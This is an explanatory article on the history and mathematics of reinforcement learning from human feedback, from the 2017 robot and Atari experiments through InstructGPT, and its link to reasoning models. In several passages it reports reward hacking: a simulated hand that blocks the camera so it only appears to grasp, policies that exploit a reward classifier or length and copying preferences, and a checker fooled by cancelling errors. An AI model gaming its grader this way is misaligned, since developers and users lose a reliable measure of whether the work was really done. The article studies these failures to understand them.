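# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as the precursor of reasoning models, and the problems that carried over

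## How a language model is trained after pretraining

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will choose, and the system in training is adjusted to produce outputs with high predicted approval. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari video games. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI credited it in the announcement of ChatGPT. Such chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that produce text, and RLHF is one of several ways developers train them. A newer method, which developers scaled up from late 2024, replaces the predicted approval with a program that checks whether the answer is right. It produced the reasoning models in use today. Both methods start from a model that has already been pretrained.

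### Pretraining

In pretraining, developers collect text, mostly from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, part of a course by the researcher Nathan Lambert, puts the usual amount at between 5 trillion and more than 50 trillion tokens. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns a great deal about facts and questions without being told what either is, because that knowledge helps with prediction.

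Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly continues with George W. Bush, then runs on, as a web page might, through the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and some facts about the calendar for 2009.

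A pretrained model can handle a request worse than a half-finished sentence, because it may continue the request instead of answering it. The Decoder, a technology news site, published an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 produced similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was predicting how the text would continue if it came from a random web page. On a page of exercises, the text after one exercise is most likely to be another exercise.

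In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting web text is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making the model bigger does not by itself remove the difference. A skilled user can often get around the problem by writing the beginning of a document whose natural continuation is the answer. But Calvin University's lecture slides, *Training Pipeline*, point out that users have to work out what such a document would look like, and that the internet has few clean examples of someone receiving an instruction and simply carrying it out.

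Suppose a user asks a base model to add up the prime numbers below 20 and explain the answer briefly. The model may well produce the correct total, 77, but it may also produce the next question on a worksheet or a forum thread about whether 1 is a prime.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The objective is still to predict text, as in pretraining, but Lambert describes two practical changes. Developers wrap each message in markers that show whether it comes from the user or the assistant, so that the model can tell a request from a reply. They also leave the prompt out of the training signal, so the model learns to write replies rather than to predict users' questions. SFT uses far less data than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000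 prompts for InstructGPT, their instruction-following version of GPT-3. Lambert and others at the Allen Institute for AI used about a million, with mostly machine-written answers, for Tülu 3, an open model they released in 2024.

After SFT on examples that include short worked sums, the model answers the user's question about primes by listing some numbers, giving a total and stopping. The total may still be wrong. SFT trains the model to match example answers token by token, and an answer that wrongly counts 1 as a prime and gets 78 matches a correct one at almost every token.

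*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that imitation can't teach what people can judge but not demonstrate. The model copies the expert's steps without learning why they were good or what to do when no example fits. At best, it becomes as good as the expert.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that last claim for narrow or weak examples but objects to it as a general rule, because the SFT objective doesn't depend on where the examples came from. Developers can have a model write many answers to each prompt, keep the best ones and fine-tune on those. The selection then determines how good the model can get. This correction is fair, but the method relies on something other than imitation to select the answers, so developers need a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

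### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is based on that judgement. In its general form, a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that begins by switching the heater on and off at random. It earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and gradually learns to heat the room when it is cold.

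With a language model, the policy is the model itself and an action is usually a whole answer. One round of training goes like this:

1. The developers draw a prompt from a large collection.
2. The policy generates several answers, which differ because it picks each token partly by chance.
3. A grader gives each answer a score. "Grader" here covers anything that scores outputs in training, whether a program or another model.
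4. An algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the high-scoring answers become likelier and the low-scoring ones less likely.

Suppose the policy answers the prime-number request four times. Two answers reach 77, one reaches 78, and one discusses the history of Greek mathematics instead. If the grader scores the first two higher, the update makes answers like them more probable, without anyone having to write an example answer. The low scores are useful too, because they steer the model away from particular things it has just done, whereas SFT only shows it what to do.

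The method works only if the policy sometimes succeeds. If all four answers are wrong and score the same, the policy learns almost nothing from the round. This is one reason SFT usually comes first. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* needed it before its outputs were well-formed enough to grade. Step 4 also has a subtler weakness. A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which part earned it, so the update strengthens whatever tends to accompany high scores, useful or not. If the correct answers also happen to open with a compliment, the compliment becomes more likely too. To limit the changes, developers commonly add a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy's answers drift away from those of the starting model.

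### Two sources for the score

All of this requires a grader, and for most of what people ask of a chatbot, nobody can write one as a formula. Lambert illustrates the difficulty by asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, one by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A program could count rhymes, but training on that count would produce poems that rhyme and might be bad in other ways. The user's sum poses a smaller version of this problem. It is easy to define a correct answer but harder to define a brief one, because an explanation can be too brief, and whether it explains anything depends on the reader. People also disagree with one another, their preferences change over time, and the way an interface displays the options affects what they pick. The contractors who compared answers for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other about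 73% of the time.

RLHF avoids having to define a good answer by asking people to compare answers. Picking the better of two explanations is much easier than stating what makes an explanation good, and usually easier than writing one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score predicting how people would rank the answer. The reward model then grades the language model's answers during training, because there are far more of them than people could read. Researchers worked out the mathematics of this method between 2017 and 2020. Ouyang and colleagues, who hired about 40 contractors, wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than to "human values" in general.

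The other way is to train only on tasks that a program can check. Lambert and colleagues named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in their 2024 work on Tülu 3. Lambert gives the example of summing the primes below 20. The model puts its final number in a marked box, and a few lines of code extract the number, compare it with 77 and give a reward of 1 or 0. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests. Lambert's group first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards, but an answer can often be checked even when there is no single right one, since many programs can pass the same tests.

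The two graders can score answers to the same request very differently. The table shows invented answers to the prime-number question and the scores each grader would likely give them.

| Answer | Reward model learned from people's choices | Program that checks the total |
|---|---|---|
| Names the eight primes, gives 77, two sentences | High | 1 |
| Friendly and well laid out, counts 1 as a prime, gives 78 | Perhaps high, if the people comparing answers seldom redo the sum | 0 |
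| Gives 77 after a page of rambling | Probably low | 1 |
| Adds 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19, gives 77 | Depends on whether people notice the 9 | 1 |

The last row leaves out 2 and 7 and includes 9, which is not a prime. These errors cancel in the sum, so a checker that tests only the total gives the row full reward.

### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. It helps because each new token depends on the text so far, so the model can use earlier steps to work out later ones. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. The first prominent ones were OpenAI's o1, in September 2024, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in January 2025.

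Lambert compares R1 with DeepSeek V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, on a request for a short goldfish poem. V3 produces the poem at once. R1 first writes several paragraphs about bowls, fins, rhyme schemes and how many stanzas to use. On hard problems this stage can run to thousands of tokens. Given the prime-number request, a reasoning model might list the candidates, strike out 9 and 15 as multiples of 3, recall that 1 is not prime, and add the rest twice in different orders before writing two sentences for the user. In the simplest form of RLVR, nobody grades this working. It gets longer because longer working raises the share of correct final answers.

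Developers kept using RLHF after RLVR was introduced. In R1's last stage of training, DeepSeek combined checkable problems with reward models of human preference, and Lambert notes that reasoning models still use a lot of RLHF. For the user with the sum, the checker pushes the model towards 77, and the preference training keeps the explanation short and readable. A model trained with both methods can therefore pick up the faults of both the checker and the reward models.

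Training after pretraining also takes a much larger share of computing power than it once did. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data needed for pretraining, and suggested that it mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reproduces estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. Pretraining falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining rise from 5% to 55%. These figures make it hard to treat the later stages as minor refinement, and the increase means that models are optimised far more heavily for whatever the grader measures. The stages have also become less distinct, because developers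 now train the model on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. Lambert thinks it unclear whether a true base model, with little ability to reason in writing, still exists anywhere.

### What the grader gets wrong

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that departs from the real goal as a result of training on a stand-in for it. Reward models and checkers are both stand-ins. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that they share a structural flaw because each discards part of what people want: a reward model reduces varied, context-dependent values to one number, and a checker grades the final answer but not the steps that led to it.

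Researchers disagree about how much the second flaw matters. Lambert holds that models resist this sort of failure on mathematics and code, which is why most developers use no learned reward model there. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a split in the field. Some researchers share Lambert's view and attribute any gaming of the checker to the base model, while others point to evidence that training can greatly amplify a small amount of gaming.

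Some failures of RLHF seem to come from human judges. For example, a model has little reason to learn flattery from a program that compares two numbers. If the problems with RLHF came mainly from people, moving to checkable answers should have removed much of the trouble. If they came from optimising hard for any imperfect score, reasoning models should show the same problems in a new form. Comparing reasoning models with earlier RLHF models can therefore help show which failures came from learning the reward from people and which come from optimising any imperfect score.

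## 2017 to 2020: learning a reward from human comparisons

RLHF took its present form between 2017 and 2020 in three projects at OpenAI, the first of them a collaboration with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The researchers began with simulated robots and video games, where they could often measure success independently, and ended with summaries that people preferred to human-written ones.

### Robots and video games

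People can easily recognise a backflip, but a formula that rewards one has to combine a robot's rotation, height and speed at every instant. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how its researchers spent two hours writing such a formula for a simulated one-legged robot. The formula produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one than the robot learned from human comparisons.

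Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with a person's choices. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent, the program that controlled the robot or played the game, learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from predicted rewards.
2. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare them.
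3. A reward model learned to predict the person's choices, and its predictions became the rewards in step 1.

As a result, the contractors had to judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) puts the share at about 0.1%. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people found it much easier to say consistently which clip was better than how good each one was.

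On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, training on human choices worked better than training on the game's own score. An agent moving at random rarely scores because it rarely overtakes another car, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing one. In Qbert, the agent never got beyond the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each result with real human feedback came from a single training run, so the differences between games are only weak evidence about where the method works.

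Training the robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The task had no true reward to measure the result against, so the researchers could only watch the robot and see that it flipped, landed upright and did it again.

When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and hit the ball back and forth endlessly. The reward model had learned only from early, clumsy play, so it gave poor predictions for later play. Collecting new comparisons throughout training largely prevents this.

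The other failure, described by OpenAI, involved a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to block the camera's view of it, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A reward model that predicted the judge's choices perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour, and more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

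### From choices to scores

To train the reward model, the researchers used a rule for connecting scores to choices that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The rule resembles the Elo rating system in chess.

Suppose each answer has a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. An answer three times as strong as its rival then wins three times out of four. A neural network can output negative numbers, so the Bradley-Terry model treats its score, r, as the logarithm of the strength:

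P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The probability of many independent choices is a product, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum. Reversing the sign gives a loss, a quantity that training tries to reduce. For one comparison it is:

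loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training raises A's score relative to B's. If the person chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the answer the person rejected, so it is 0.27 when the person picks A and 0.73 when the person picks B.

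If people compare the same two answers 100 times and choose A 73 times, the average loss is lowest when their scores differ by about 1. The gap therefore reflects how often people prefer A, not necessarily how much better A is.

The scores also have no natural zero, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 predict the same choices as 1.2 and 0.2. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy under the training objective described below. One answer scoring higher than another therefore doesn't show that either is good.

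### Applying the method to text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. The tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

Contractors chose the best of four outputs, which let them compare more options for the time they spent reading each prompt. The Bradley-Terry rule extends easily to four outputs, with each output's chance of being chosen equal to exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all four. The researchers had tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, many ratings clustered on a few values such as 7 and 8, and standards drifted as the model's outputs changed.

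The style tasks needed only 5,000 choices. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations over the original model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

Language introduced a new problem because a language model can produce any string of tokens, including strings unlike anything in the reward model's training data, whereas a simulated robot can only make movements that the physics allows. In one test, researchers used a classifier of product reviews as the reward and trained the policy to maximize it without constraint. The policy produced continuations that the classifier rated as very positive, such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

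### The KL penalty and the best possible policy

The solution was the KL penalty. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to some prompt, and π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives it. Training tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers the policy gives. It equals zero when the policy matches the starting model and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the starting model. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model.

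Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and within the range where the reward model is reliable. In the style tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labelers judged only style.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in four steps:

1. Put both terms inside one average over the policy's answers: r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)).
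2. Move the reward inside the logarithm, using r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β). The quantity to average becomes −β log(π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))).
3. The weights π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide each weight by it to get a proper set of probabilities, π*. The objective is now β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).
4. Z doesn't depend on the policy, so only the KL term matters. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when its two arguments are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself.

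In full:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The best policy therefore multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, the first answer keeps its weight of 0.9, since exp(0) is 1. The second answer's weight becomes 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives the second answer a probability of 0.45.

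| β | Factor applied to the second answer | Its probability under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | over 0.999 |

With β at 0.5, a policy that always gave the second answer would get a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.5 × log 10, or 1.15. It would do worse than the starting model, which gets a reward of 0.1 and has no penalty. With β at 0.1, the penalty would be only 0.23, so switching almost entirely to the second answer is worthwhile.

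The choice of β therefore reflects how much developers trust the reward model. If the score of 1 is a mistake and the second answer is actually worse, a policy trained with β at 0.1 gives the worse answer almost every time. Training with this penalty also can't produce an answer that the starting model would never give, because the formula multiplies that answer's starting probability, which is zero.

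A coding error during the project showed that text can be fluent but bad. The error reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored text that labelers rated low, but training also still pulled the model towards natural language. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished.

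The loss and the objective are still standard, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses both in the same form. But developers no longer always train a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π* expresses the reward in terms of the policy, as β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) plus β log Z. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts their scores. Rafailov and colleagues used this to train a language model directly on people's choices, a method they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO still assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes how people choose.

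### What PPO does

We can write down a formula for the best policy but can't compute it directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many to add up even when answers are short. RLHF instead approaches the best policy gradually, by generating answers and learning from their scores. Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano and colleagues had used two older algorithms.

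In each round of PPO, the policy generates a batch of answers, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates the policy's expected reward. The advantage is the actual reward minus this estimate. If an answer earns 0.8 and the estimate was 0.5, its advantage is 0.3. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. This comparison matters because an answer to an easy prompt can score well and still be worse than the policy's usual answers to that prompt.

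PPO then reuses the same batch for several small updates, which avoids generating more answers but can change the policy too much based on one batch. To prevent this, PPO limits how much a change in a token's probability can improve the objective, commonly to a change of 20%. If a good token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy generated it, raising that to 0.36 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. After these updates, the policy generates a new batch and the process repeats.

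Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with a 20% limit. Without any limit or penalty, it averaged −0.39 because it did far worse than random on one task.

The limit controls how much the policy changes in each round, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. RLHF therefore commonly also uses the KL penalty, which controls how far the policy ends up from the starting model.

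PPO takes a lot of computing. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, counts four models that it involves: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting model and the value function. Some later algorithms leave out the value function to save memory. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to replace PPO's clipping limit but still starts from PPO.

### Summaries that copied

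On the summarising tasks, after 60,000 human choices, labelers preferred the summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' model to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But the model mostly copied from the source, copying whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, although it learned to skip greetings and other unhelpful openings.

Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries, and found 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones accurate. For a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often mixed up names. Labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, so a model could do well by copying accurate sentences.

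That doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied text to good human summaries. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summaries. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers disagreed with these choices, judging the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They suspected labelers were working quickly by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

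The agreement rates support this suspicion. Two of the researchers picked the same best summary out of four about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. A researcher and a labeler agreed only about 40% of the time. The reward model had learned the labelers' preferences, which differed from what the researchers had meant to ask for.

### Better judges, better summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept the method and focused on the people making the comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so the contractors earned nothing extra by rushing. They trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. They also collected comparisons in large batches, because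 poor labelling had been hard to catch when each choice was used in training almost immediately.

The models, built like GPT-3, had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned them on Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters, keeping only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens to reduce the effect of length. They then gathered 64,832 pairwise comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model on them with the Bradley-Terry loss, and trained the policy using PPO with a KL penalty.

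Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. A model about ten times larger, trained only by imitation, scored 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model reached about 70%, and labelers gave its summaries full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, against 23% for the human-written ones. The models also summarised news articles well without any training on news summaries, which suggests they had learned something more general than how Reddit users write summaries.

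Length accounts for part of this success. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policy learned to write close to the maximum length. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, the larger model's win rate fell from 70% to about 65%. The reward model preferred longer summaries more strongly than people did. When labelers had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63%. The researchers also found that optimising too hard against an earlier reward model made the summaries worse.

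Labelers in this project agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so the labelers seem to have judged by much the same standard as the people who set the task. The copying in the 2019 project makes it a serious worry that labelers simply taught the model their own tastes and then rated it highly for matching them, but these agreement rates are better evidence against that.

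It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the researchers couldn't put similar work into collecting excellent example summaries, so the imitation models learned from whatever Reddit users had written. The experiment shows that RLHF beat imitation of ordinary summaries, but it didn't test imitation of very good ones.

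### What the method assumes

The Bradley-Terry model scores quality on a single scale. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will choose A over C 88% of the time, because the score differences add up. But people may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its coverage, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Ziegler and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem when labelers had to choose among four summaries that each had a different fault.

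A single scale also hides disagreement between people. A 73% preference for A could mean that everyone slightly prefers it, or that about three quarters of people strongly prefer it and the rest strongly object. The reward model gives the same scores in both cases. Stiennon and colleagues thought this was manageable for summaries but expected problems on tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. They proposed hiring labelers for those tasks from the groups the model would affect.

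The method also needs judges to be reasonably consistent. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that mistakes become very rare as the difference in quality grows, but a tired or distracted person can press the wrong button even on an easy comparison. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Random mistakes mostly add noise to the scores, and more comparisons help average them out. But if judges share a habit, such as favouring long or copied summaries, more comparisons don't remove it. The reward model learns to score the favoured features as part of what makes an answer good, and the policy learns to exploit them.

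Finally, the judges have to be able to tell which answer is better. The researchers could fix the robot hand with white lines because they could see that it wasn't holding anything. A reader can likewise check a summary against a short Reddit post. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to extend the method to answers that would take a person a lot of research to check, and suggested training other AI systems to help.

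## 2022: training models to follow instructions

The early projects used RLHF to teach one task at a time. In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic used it to train general assistants, which had to respond to whatever a person typed. In January OpenAI made its assistant, InstructGPT, the default model on its API, the service through which outside developers use its models. In March Ouyang and colleagues published a full account of how they had built it. OpenAI trained the API models on the same human feedback as the models in that account, but with a somewhat different method.

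### Collecting requests and rankings

OpenAI wanted to train on real requests, but customers rarely typed plain instructions into GPT-3, which handled them badly. The contractors therefore wrote the first prompts, basing some on uses that people on the API's waiting list had described. OpenAI trained an early model to imitate good answers to such prompts and released it for testing in early 2021. Most of the later prompts came from customers who tried this model on a web page called the Playground. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from each customer, and tested the finished models on requests from customers whose prompts they hadn't used in training.

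Nearly half of the requests were for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. About 96% of the data was in English.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by contractors | From customers | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

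OpenAI hired the roughly 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Its researchers tested how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were best, aiming for about 75% agreement. They also graded the candidates' own answers to delicate requests. Those selected had therefore already shown that they judged much as the researchers did.

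The contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing InstructGPT's training data. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said was what they really cared about.

### The training objective

A ranking of 4 answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of 9 contains 36. The reward model used the same Bradley-Terry loss as in the summarising work, averaged over all the pairs from one prompt so that a prompt with 9 answers did not count six times as much as a prompt with 4. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, each answer appeared in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by putting all of a prompt's pairs into the same update, which also took less computation because the reward model had to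 score each answer only once.

Policies of every size learned from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers had tried one with 175 billion, but its training could be unstable.

The reinforcement learning stage used PPO with a KL penalty, as before. Ouyang and colleagues then added a third term, which rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text:

average reward − β × KL + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

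They called this version PPO-ptx and set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. For each answer the policy generated, they also drew eight pieces of text from GPT-3's original training data. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained this way.

### What improved

Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest, 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters.

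Part of that advantage comes from the fact that GPT-3 wasn't trained to follow instructions. The researchers therefore gave it a few-shot prompt, an opening passage with examples that led it to follow them. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good openings, and the team used the one that led to the highest reward model scores. InstructGPT still won 71% of the time against GPT-3 with this prompt.

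InstructGPT also beat GPT-3 models fine-tuned on two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. It won 78% of comparisons against the model trained on FLAN and 79% against the model trained on T0. Those collections consist largely of tasks a program can easily score, such as classification and question answering. Such tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

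On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common myths, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The 1.3-billion-parameter version, however, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

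Training made InstructGPT better at following instructions, including instructions to write offensive text. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. This advantage disappeared without that instruction, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when prompted to use biased and offensive language.

Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. The tests compare the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences, such as one in which a mechanic is "he" and one in which the mechanic is "she". An unbiased model would give both the same probability. When InstructGPT was told to be respectful, its probabilities favored one sentence or the other more strongly, which counts as more bias on these tests.

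### The alignment tax

RLHF made the model worse at some things GPT-3 could already do. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and worried that it would give developers a reason to use the unaligned model. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without pretraining text | RLHF with pretraining text (PPO-ptx) |
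|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage, some without an answer | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic on a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag: choosing the most sensible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

PPO-ptx removed the loss on SQuADv2, surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, and recovered most of the loss on the other two benchmarks. It recovered much less when the prompts contained no worked examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, plain RLHF 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. A model trained by imitation alone scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning can't be the main cause of that loss.

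The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty. When they raised it to as much as 100 times the normal size on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the reward fell sharply, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' requests, so it does little to protect skills those requests seldom use. Training on pretraining text exercises such skills directly. But that text also contains harmful material from the web, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that mixing it in could make some unwanted behaviour more likely.

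### Following instructions that nobody trained

For alignment research, the most important claim about InstructGPT was that it had learned to follow instructions in general. People can't supervise a model on every task, so the method is much more useful if good behaviour carries over to tasks they never judged.

The evidence of generalization is strongest for new judges. Contractors who had produced no training data, and who hadn't taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. InstructGPT's advantage therefore didn't depend only on the quirks of a few individuals.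 But the new contractors came from the same two companies as the original ones, so the results are weak evidence about people with very different backgrounds.

There is much less evidence for new kinds of task. Very little of the fine-tuning data was code or text in languages other than English, and contractors generally skipped items they didn't have the expertise to judge. Yet when asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one in French, while GPT-3 responded with more ideas for stories. When asked what a list in a short program was for, InstructGPT explained it, though not quite correctly, and GPT-3 turned the question into a multiple-choice quiz.

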